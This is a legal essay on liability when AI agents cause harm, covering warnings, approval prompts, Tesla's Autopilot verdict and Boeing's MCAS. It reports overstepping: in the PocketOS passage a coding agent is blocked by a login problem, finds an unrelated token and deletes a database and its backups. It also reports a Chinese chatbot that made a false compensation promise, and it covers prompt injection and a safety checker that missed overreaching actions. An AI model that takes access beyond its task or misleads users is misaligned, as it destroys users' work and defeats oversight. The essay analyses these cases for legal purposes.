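American law sometimes lets a manufacturer warn an intermediary instead of the user. In most states, for example, a prescription drug's manufacturer can warn the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. But the comparison with a doctor is weak for a deployer that adds an agent to its app, because the deployer usually does not examine each user's files and advise them on the risks.

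Suppliers of raw materials are a closer comparison. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier may leave it to a buyer to pass on a warning only if the buyer knew of the danger and the supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to tell others. The defendant, an asbestos broker, lost its appeal against a jury verdict because it had not shown such reliance.

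Suppose Baude's university had built its own assistant on Anthropic's model. Anthropic could say that it had told the university about the risk of deletion, but it would have a better defence if its contract required the university to show users a specific warning and it had some reason to believe the university did so. New York's highest court similarly said in *Liriano* that the need for a warning depends on what the injured worker knew, not what his employer knew.

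### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), Roberto Martinez tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned mechanics not to do this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. The tyre exploded and injured Martinez. His experts testified that a different wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion.

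The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the finding that the design was defective. It followed the *Restatement (Third)*, under which a manufacturer that could reasonably make a product safer usually has to do so, even if it has given a clear warning. Users miss warnings, forget them or get distracted, and a better design protects them anyway. The court in the router case likewise allowed a separate design claim over the lack of an interlock, a device that stops a machine from running in an unsafe state.

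In the invented example used earlier, lost files cost an average of 50 cents per user, and keeping deleted files for 30 days costs 20 cents per user and prevents nine-tenths of the loss. If a prominent warning persuades one user in five to copy the folder first, which protects those users completely, the average loss falls to 40 cents. Keeping deleted files would still prevent 36 cents of that loss for 20 cents, so the warning does not excuse the developer from doing it. The design change would cost more than it saved only if more than about 56 percent of users followed the warning, and even that figure ignores the time they would spend copying folders.

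Some risks have no complete technical solution, so protecting users from them depends more on warnings. No developer has eliminated prompt injection, for example, and an agent that could not read web pages or emails would be of little use.

### What companies tell users about their agents

Anthropic gave users fairly specific warnings in its January 2026 announcement launching Cowork. It said that Claude could take destructive actions, such as deleting local files, if instructed to. It advised users to be very clear about such actions because Claude might misinterpret an instruction. It also explained prompt injection.

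When OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, it warned that hidden instructions in a page or email could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was logged in, or to do things the user did not intend. It suggested that users run the agent while logged out and watch what it did.

| Warning | File deletion | Spending | Hidden instructions | Suggested precaution |
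|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print in chat apps | No | No | No | Check the answers |
| Cowork announcement | Yes | No | Yes | Give clear instructions; limit which folders Claude can see |
| Atlas announcement | No; the agent could not open the computer's files | Only as an unintended action | Yes | Stay logged out; watch the agent |

The small print doesn't meet most of the requirements for an adequate warning. It is in the right place, but it doesn't cover any of the harms that an agent can cause and a chatbot can't, and checking an answer doesn't help after the agent has deleted a file.

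The announcements are much better, but many users will never read them. The Cowork warning also links deletion to unclear instructions. Baude's request was simple and clear, so even a careful reader in his position might have concluded that his files were safe. Advice to work on a copy would have been more useful to him.

Users must also be able to take the precautions they are told to take. Anthropic's guidance for Cowork advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this was unfair to non-programmers. An ordinary user has little idea what a suspicious action looks like.

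### Experiments on disclaimers

Researchers have tested whether warnings change how much people rely on AI, though mostly with chatbot answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school admission test or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing advice from a language model. The researchers compared three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. These methods generally made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people also rejected good advice, so they did not get better at deciding when to follow it.

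The wording of a warning can affect how much users rely on an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some people who saw the first-person version still relied on wrong answers.

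A notice in the terms of use will reach far fewer people. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fake social network. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the participants missed that clause.

Both sides could use this research in court. A company could cite the disclaimer studies to rebut the heeding presumption, since people often behave much the same after seeing a disclaimer. A user could reply that if general disclaimers work poorly, the company should have given a more specific warning or changed the design. None of the three experiments involved an agent that could delete anything, and people might pay more attention to a warning about losing their own files than to one about a test question.

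### The Hangzhou ruling on a chatbot's false answer

A Chinese court has accepted general notices about AI errors as part of a company's defence, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in 浙江法治报 credited to journalists from the Supreme People's Court's newspaper.

In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses and insisted it was right when Liang objected. According to City News Service, it then promised, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". When Liang showed it the university's official admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did so, asking for 9,999 yuan.

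The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a promise, either for itself or as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce such an offer or shown that it was willing to be bound by the chatbot's output, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. Song and Wang date the decision to December 2025, while Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

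The court treated the chatbot as a service and not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It then described three duties of care. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, take the usual technical steps to make answers more accurate, and tell users clearly and prominently that the answers may be wrong. This warning must be immediate in particular situations where important interests are at stake.

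The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. The court found these measures sufficient. Liang offered no evidence of a missed application or any other loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected Liang's decision about where to apply.

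The court accepted general notices, even though choosing a university seems to involve important interests. Liang's case was a poor test of whether those notices were enough, because Liang had lost nothing that a more urgent warning could have prevented. The notices did at least describe the kind of error that occurred, but they would not have covered an agent erasing Liang's application essay.

Xiao Wan, who heads one of the court's divisions, said the public should treat such systems as aids to writing and research, and check their output before making decisions. That advice suits written answers better than actions an agent has already taken.

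The court's reasons for rejecting product liability may also be weaker for agents. It thought that a general chatbot had no specific purpose to test its quality against, and that information is not usually very dangerous. But a company can test whether a file-handling agent deletes documents it was asked to edit, and the harm comes from the deletion rather than from information.

In September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance on AI disputes (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Courts must apply ordinary fault liability unless a law sets a stricter standard, and the guidance deals separately with defective AI products. When judging fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, how much harm it could do, and what its developer and provider did to prevent that harm. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the guidance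 is judicial policy and creates no new law, but carries considerable practical authority.

The Hangzhou result may not always protect companies. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions it alongside another case in which a provider was liable after its AI invented a criminal offence. Under the new guidance, a court could accept a general notice from a chatbot provider but expect more from a company whose agent can delete files or spend money without supervision.

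## What approving or supervising an agent commits the user to

Many agents stop before a risky step and use an approval prompt to ask the user's permission to continue. Others keep working while the user is supposed to watch. Both arrangements give the company an extra argument after an accident. If Claude had asked Baude whether it could delete his syllabus and he had clicked "Allow", Anthropic would say the deletion was his own decision.

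### What a click on "Allow" shows

A click proves that someone pressed a button. Its legal effect depends on what the user understood at the time, or should have understood.

A user who reads the prompt "Permanently delete Fall 2026 syllabus? You cannot undo this." and clicks "Allow" has authorised the deletion, so he would struggle to call it a defect. If he had another basis for a claim, the company would have a good argument that he assumed the risk. But if the prompt wrongly described the syllabus as a duplicate, he agreed only to lose a spare copy, and the company could not rely on that approval to excuse the loss of the original.

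Many approval prompts are hard for a non-expert to understand. An agent may ask a history teacher to approve a line of code that deletes every file with "2023" in its name, and he may have no idea what the code does. If so, he has not assumed the risk, because he did not understand it. A jury could still reduce his award if it found that he was careless to approve something he couldn't read. But if the agent had already asked forty times that afternoon, always for something harmless, and would not finish the job without an answer, the jury might decide that a reasonable person would have approved it too.

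A user can also switch on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. He knows it will do things he hasn't seen, but not that it will delete his syllabus, so what the company told him about the setting matters a lot. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the option to skip permission requests has the word "dangerously" in its name, so anyone who turns it on has notice of a general danger. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look unsafe. Someone who chooses that mode has some reason to think his files are protected. But Anthropic reported that the checker missed 17 percent of a small set of real actions that went further than the user wanted.

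Courts have yet to rule on an agent's approval prompts, so the table below applies the rules for older products.

| What the user did | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Approved a specific act that he understood | Assumption of risk, or no defect to sue over |
| Approved a prompt he could not understand | A percentage reduction if a reasonable user would have stopped; otherwise none |
| Switched on automatic approval despite a clear warning | Usually a percentage reduction |
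| Left automatic approval on because it was the default | Usually none |
| Saw the agent making mistakes and let it continue | A percentage reduction for the later losses, or assumption of risk |

The company's own logs may be the only record of what the user saw. An entry that reads "permission granted" is weak evidence of what the user approved unless the company can also reproduce the prompt.

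### The driver in Benavides v. Tesla

An important American verdict on supervising an automated system arose from a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and control the car's speed, but the driver had to pay constant attention. McGee was on the phone trying to book a flight with an airline, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

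The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that McGee conceded he had not been looking, though he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at his speed. He also conceded that he had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 miles an hour that Autopilot allowed on that road, and that he knew the car would not stop at stop signs and that driving safely was his responsibility. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked car.

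McGee had ignored many earlier warnings. Autopilot sounded an alert when a driver seemed inattentive, and a driver who kept ignoring the alerts received a "strikeout", which disabled the system. The driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla's system recorded this misuse, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

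The victims' side argued that the design was defective in three ways:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road with a stop sign.
- The monitoring system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel, and a driver could restart Autopilot almost immediately after a strikeout.
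- The car did not brake or sound a collision warning, although it had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Judge Beth Bloom allowed the design and warning claims to go to trial. She found that the carelessness of the driver, McGee, did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

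### How the jury reached $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's estate at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate anyone. The total came to $242.57 million, which the website CarComplaints breaks down in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

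Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, and their award was not reduced for any carelessness of their own. McGee had settled with them separately. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing.

The verdict shows that a jury may hold a company partly responsible even when the person supervising its product has admitted serious carelessness, but it does not show that a careless user can make the company pay for his own loss. If a jury put the same 67 percent of the fault for a $30,000 loss on an agent's user, he would recover $9,900 in California and nothing in Texas.

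### Tesla's arguments and the replies

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said he had kept a hand on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, so he was driving the car himself. It also argued that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from speeding or reaching for his phone. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore had conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot.

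The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. Another of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought he had trusted the car to compensate for his inattention. One expert also thought a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Cummings admitted that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. But after investigating other crashes, the federal road safety regulator had concluded that Tesla's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Before McGee bought his car, a federal accident investigator also recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers more effectively.

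Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the collision. It said the Model S had detected the Tahoe only through a background program that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have made the car stop for imaginary hazards. Tesla's evidence included crash tests on other cars. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) excluded daytime tests at 25 miles an hour because they were too different from the crash, but admitted night-time tests at about McGee's speed. The testers had switched off driver assistance in all the cars. Tesla said this matched McGee's situation because he had overridden Autopilot, but the plaintiffs said the relevant features were still working.

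This evidence answers the complaint about braking well. It answers the other two less well, because Tesla could have made drivers wait longer after a strikeout without new braking technology.

On warnings, Tesla said everyone knows the danger of driving without looking at the road. It also said better wording could not have helped, because McGee had never opened the manual and had ignored the car's alerts. That is a strong argument about the manual, and it resembles the one that defeated the mother in *Ramirez*, who had not read the aspirin label. But a driver's habit of ignoring alerts can also be evidence that the company should have used something stronger than alerts.

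In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Stempel. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858).

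Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups, argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more. The groups think manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. An agent's developer could make the same argument about approval prompts, which are also a voluntary safety feature. But the risk-utility test already accounts for the cost of each extra safeguard, and a developer that dropped its prompts would make its product easier to attack.

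The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that they are unavailable against a manufacturer that followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than someone else. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. Tesla thinks the Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensation, $42.57 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the court could still change or overturn the verdict.

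Even if the verdict against Tesla survives, a court should be careful about applying it to office software. Like *Sanchez*, the case concerned a licensed driver, and McGee could have braked. An agent's user may be unable to see what the agent is doing or to stop it. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla even though McGee had a clear view of the road, so a user who saw only a spinning icon should usually bear much less than two-thirds.

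### When a safeguard should have allowed for the mistake

Courts have sometimes refused to count a user's mistake against him at all. The leading example is *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1972. John Bexiga Jr. operated a punch press in a factory. About every ten seconds, he placed a metal disc in the machine by hand, then pressed a foot pedal to bring down a heavy ram. Once, he pressed the pedal while his right hand was still under the ram, and it crushed his hand.

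Havir had sold the press without any safety device. An engineer testified that Havir could have fitted a guard to keep the operator's hands out, or two start buttons far enough apart that he would need both hands to press them. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It also refused to let Havir argue that Bexiga had been careless, because his mistake was "the very eventuality the safety devices were designed to guard against". Otherwise the manufacturer could have a duty to protect workers from such mistakes yet owe nothing when it failed to.

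The reasoning fits approval prompts well. Someone who answers dozens of prompts will eventually click "Allow" on the wrong one, much as someone who presses a pedal every ten seconds will eventually press it too soon. A folder that keeps deleted files for 30 days protects users from that mistake. Under *Bexiga*, a developer that unreasonably left it out could not use the mistaken click as a defense.

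Critics object that full compensation removes the user's reason to take care. A worker has a strong reason to keep his hand out of a press even if a court would compensate him for the injury, but money can replace most of what a user loses when an agent deletes his accounts. A user who expected full compensation might therefore stop reading approval prompts. Only the user can easily prevent some mistakes, such as deleting the wrong one of two files, because only he knows which one matters.

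The objection has some force, although few people would risk a year's work on the chance of winning a lawsuit. The better answer is that courts no longer face the choice the New Jersey judges faced in 1972, when any finding of carelessness would have defeated Bexiga's whole claim. New Jersey adopted comparative fault the following year, and a jury can now put 10 percent of the blame on a user who clicked too quickly and still leave the company with most of the loss.

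*Bexiga* also concerned a factory. In *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979), the same court explained that an employee working at an assigned machine has no real choice about the danger. That reasoning applies to an office worker whose employer requires him to use an agent, but less clearly to someone who installs one at home. Other courts might reject *Bexiga*. The Supreme Court of Texas held Sanchez responsible for not securing his truck, even though a better transmission would have protected him from that mistake.

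### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. It called the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users who approve 93 percent of 1,000 requests refuse 70, and if only ten requests were dangerous, those refusals could include all ten. A better measure would be how many dangerous requests users approved.

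In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seemed to be monitoring its work generally instead of approving each step. That may be sensible for a programmer who can recognise a mistake in progress, but a beginner who copied the setting would have less protection.

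Most people who use Claude Code write software, so older research on phones gives a better idea of how ordinary people handle permission requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Just 3 percent of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

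*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested supervision more directly. In the study, 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, with participants involved to varying degrees in each stage. The agent worked well when its plan was good and people helped at the right points. But people easily trusted a bad plan that looked plausible, which is when the company most needs them to object.

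Even users trained in AI can miss its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, to diagnose cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received sound advice. If trained doctors miss errors in their own field, a court should hesitate before expecting a history teacher to catch an agent's mistakes in file management.

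A company could reply that common behaviour is not always reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few owners carried them. A jury could similarly decide that approving prompts without reading them is careless, even if most people do it.

The same figures also count against the company. A developer whose own data show that users approve 93 percent of prompts can't easily say that it expected them to read every one carefully. Tesla had a similar difficulty with McGee's 23 strikeouts, which were evidence of both his carelessness and what the company knew about it. A developer could respond by prompting users only before actions they cannot undo. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved files and websites had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

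### The PocketOS deletion

A professional user should expect less sympathy than Baude. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a problem with its login details stopped it. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file.

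PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, but the token also let the agent delete data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. In nine seconds, the agent used it to delete a storage volume and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion required no confirmation. Railway later recovered the data.

Nobody at PocketOS approved that deletion, so assumption of risk would be a poor defence. Crane's staff could not reasonably have stepped in either, because they had nine seconds and no indication that anything was wrong. McGee, by contrast, had about eleven seconds to see a stop sign directly ahead of him.

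PocketOS would be easier to fault for the precautions it took beforehand. A software company can reasonably be expected to know where it keeps its access tokens, what they unlock and whether its backups are stored separately. Under *Sanchez*, any failure to take these precautions would count against PocketOS, because a careful software company would take them even if it never used an agent. Crane could answer that Railway had not made the token's full powers clear, and that even an expert cannot guard against a power he has no reason to suspect.

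PocketOS would also have more companies to pursue than Baude would. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway designed a system that let one command erase both a database and its backups. Each could blame the others as well as PocketOS, which, unlike Baude, had access tokens to manage.

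## When the user did not know AI was involved

Baude knew he was using Claude, McGee had switched on Autopilot himself, and Crane's staff had chosen their coding agent. Other people use software without knowing that it contains AI, or that the AI can do more than answer questions. If an agent they didn't know about destroys their work, the software company may still argue that they should have been more careful.

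No published court decision appears to rule directly on whether a user "should have known" about an AI system that the company never disclosed. In June 2026, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit said that even the broader question of who is legally responsible for an agent's actions was unsettled in the United States. A court would have to rely on general rules about knowledge and warnings, and on cases about other kinds of hidden automation.

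### Four degrees of non-disclosure

Suppose Elena, a nurse in California, has kept her household accounts in the same app for six years. They include receipts for work on her house, which she will use to reduce her tax when she sells it. One night the app updates itself and adds an agent that deletes duplicate records. Elena paid her builder in equal monthly instalments. The agent treats these as copies of a single payment, keeps one and permanently deletes the others, along with their receipts. Rebuilding the records costs her $6,000.

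What she should have known depends on what the company told her. The table shows four possibilities.

| What the company told Elena | What she did not know |
|---|---|
| "This update includes performance improvements." | The app now contained AI |
| "Ask our new AI assistant about your spending." | The assistant could delete records |
| "Our AI assistant now removes duplicate records." | In tests, it had often deleted regular payments by mistake |
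| All of the above, in paragraph 31 of the revised terms | Anything she would have learned by reading paragraph 31 |

The notice about performance improvements gave Elena nothing to act on. She may know that apps have bugs, but she had no reason to think this one had begun deciding which of her records to keep.

The invitation to ask about her spending could mislead her more than silence would, because it suggests a chatbot, whose worst mistake is a wrong answer. Even if she knew, as the company could argue, that AI was involved and that AI makes mistakes, she would double-check an answer about her grocery bills but have no reason to copy her receipts.

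If the company told her that the assistant removes duplicates, she bears more responsibility. A reasonable person might check the first few deletions, and a jury could assign her some fault if the app listed them and she never looked. But before the first deletion, only the company knew that the agent confused instalments with duplicates. This was a latent defect, one that ordinary use and inspection would not reveal, and under *Sanchez* consumers have no duty to search for defects.

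Paragraph 31 raises a different problem. Contract law may hold Elena to terms she never read, but that does not make her careless for not reading them. Few people read an app's terms, and the court in *Williams v. Gerber* did not expect shoppers to check the small print for facts that contradicted the front of the box. The company would have a much better argument if it had sent her a short email with the subject line "The app can now delete your records".

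Elena may not have accepted the terms herself. If she uses another company's agent to manage her subscriptions, that agent may have clicked "I agree" for her. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks it is uncertain whether a consumer receives notice when her agent handles a company's disclosures for her.

### The argument against "should have known"

The case for protecting a user like Elena has three premises and a conclusion:

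1. A company that says a user should have known about a risk must identify facts that would have alerted a reasonable person in her position.
2. If the company hid the AI, the user had no facts that would have alerted her to the risks specific to it.
3. The company knew about the AI and could cheaply have told her.
4. The company therefore cannot reduce her award by saying that she should have known about those risks.

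The first premise is the ordinary rule on constructive knowledge. A company defending against Elena's claim has the burden of proof, and it needs evidence like the blackened banana peel in *Anjou*.

The second premise is a factual claim and will sometimes be wrong, because hidden AI can leave traces. If the app had started sending Elena weekly messages about "what I tidied up for you", a reasonable person might have wondered what was making the changes.

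The conclusion does not strictly need the third premise, because if Elena had no reason to suspect the agent, she was not careless, even if telling her would have been expensive. The premise matters for her own claim that the company failed to warn her. Adding a sentence to an update notice is almost no burden, so under Judge Hand's formula, leaving it out is careless even if the expected loss is small. In *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, the Canadian law firm Torys says it thinks that failing to tell consumers about a product's AI could lead to a "novel failure to warn claim". As "novel" implies, courts have not yet tested the idea.

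The argument covers only risks specific to the hidden AI. Elena has always known that an app can crash and lose data, but she did not expect one to decide, without being asked, which of her records to delete. She would have been just as surprised if a badly written conventional program had done this. The hidden power to act therefore matters most, whatever technology is behind it, and the best-known example did not involve AI.

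### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down without any instruction from the pilots.

On 29 October 2018, false data from that sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The system activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false sensor data also caused MCAS to push down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died in the crash.

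Boeing had chosen not to tell the vast majority of the plane's pilots that MCAS existed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A few hours later Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that MCAS operated only far outside normal conditions and was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it. The FAA agreed.

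The committee's staff found no evidence of whether Forkner knew about the redesign. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

Printing a paragraph about MCAS would have cost Boeing almost nothing. But one of its managers' main goals was to let airlines use the plane without putting pilots through simulator training, and a new system that could push the nose down might have put that goal at risk. The company behind Elena's app might similarly fear that users would switch the agent off if they knew about it. Disclosure may therefore cost a company more than it first appears, but losing sales because customers understand the product is a poor reason to keep them uninformed.

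### The claim that the pilots should have coped

Boeing's defence was that pilots could deal with an unwanted MCAS activation without knowing about MCAS. The company assumed they would treat it as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault they already knew how to handle, and would respond within four seconds. In Boeing's view, the same two switches would stop the problem whatever the cause. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the pilots had not "completely" followed procedures.

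The argument had some support, since MCAS had also misfired on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, and that crew landed safely without having been told about the system.

This is much like telling Elena that she would have lost nothing if she had kept a backup. A general precaution makes it less important to know about a particular danger only if the precaution works against that danger. Boeing had reason to doubt that its precaution would work. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but apparently nobody told the FAA.

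A real sensor failure was also more confusing than a runaway stabilizer, because it set off several seemingly unrelated alarms at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the combined alarms. The board examined both crashes and the earlier Lion Air flight, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights.

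If these trained professionals, with their hands on the controls, could not be expected to work out in seconds what a hidden system was doing, it would be strange to expect more of a nurse whose app updated while she was asleep.

### What Boeing conceded

In November 2021, Boeing and lawyers for the families of those killed in the 737 Max crash in Ethiopia filed an agreement in a Chicago court. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing accepts sole liability for fatal 737 Max crash in Ethiopia*, Boeing admitted that it had "produced an airplane that had an unsafe condition" and that this condition was a proximate cause of the families' losses, and it agreed that the pilots were not at fault. FlightGlobal reports that juries deciding how much to award would hear about the admission.

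The judge approved the deal in the *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2021). Boeing accepted liability for all the compensatory damages the families could prove, but only in that litigation. Any trial would be about the amount of damages, and the families could gather no more evidence about who was to blame.

No court therefore decided whether Boeing was negligent in not telling pilots about MCAS. The "unsafe condition" could refer to the reliance on one sensor as easily as to the omission of MCAS from the manual. Companies also settle for reasons that have little to do with the merits of a case, such as avoiding years of unflattering evidence.

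A later admission by Boeing deals more directly with concealment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted that its employees had deceived the FAA group responsible for evaluating MCAS and deciding how much training pilots needed, and it promised not to contradict those facts in any later lawsuit. But the admission is about deceiving regulators, and a user suing over a hidden agent would usually have no regulator in a similar position.

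The 737 MAX is therefore more useful as an example than as legal authority. Boeing hid an automated system, blamed the pilots when it failed, and eventually agreed that one of the crews had done nothing wrong.

Something similar could happen with agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that when an automated system fails, blame may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. Their example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

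Mukherjee and Chang also describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request is lawful and general, and the user may not know that the other agents exist. They argue that an agent's autonomy hides the link between the request and the harm, which makes the harm difficult to foresee. So even someone who knows she is using an agent can be unaware of most of what it does.

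They worry that developers will benefit from the same reasoning, since a developer can also say that it did not foresee what its agent would do. They want courts to look at evidence such as the system's safety features and trace responsibility to the people who made those choices. The company behind Elena's app may not have predicted which receipts the agent would delete, but unlike Elena, it knew that the app had an agent that could delete them.

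### Whether everyone should assume AI is present

A company might reply that AI is now so common that a reasonable person assumes any app may contain it. *United States v. Cohen* (2024) gives this reply some support. After serving a prison sentence, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted a federal court in Manhattan to end his supervised release early. He looked for helpful cases with Google Bard, an AI chatbot, and sent the results to his lawyer, David Schwartz. Schwartz cited three cases from those results in a court filing, but none of them existed.

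Cohen, who had lost his licence to practise law, said he had understood Bard to be a "super-charged search engine". Judge Jesse Furman found this surprising because such tools had received so much press coverage. But he had no basis to doubt that Cohen had believed the cases were real, and he imposed no sanctions.

The judge was deciding whether anyone had acted in bad faith, which depends on what a person actually believed, so he did not have to decide what Cohen should have known. Google had also openly presented Bard as an AI experiment that could give inaccurate answers, but Cohen misunderstood what it was. His case would therefore help a company that had clearly labelled its agent as AI more than one that had hidden this.

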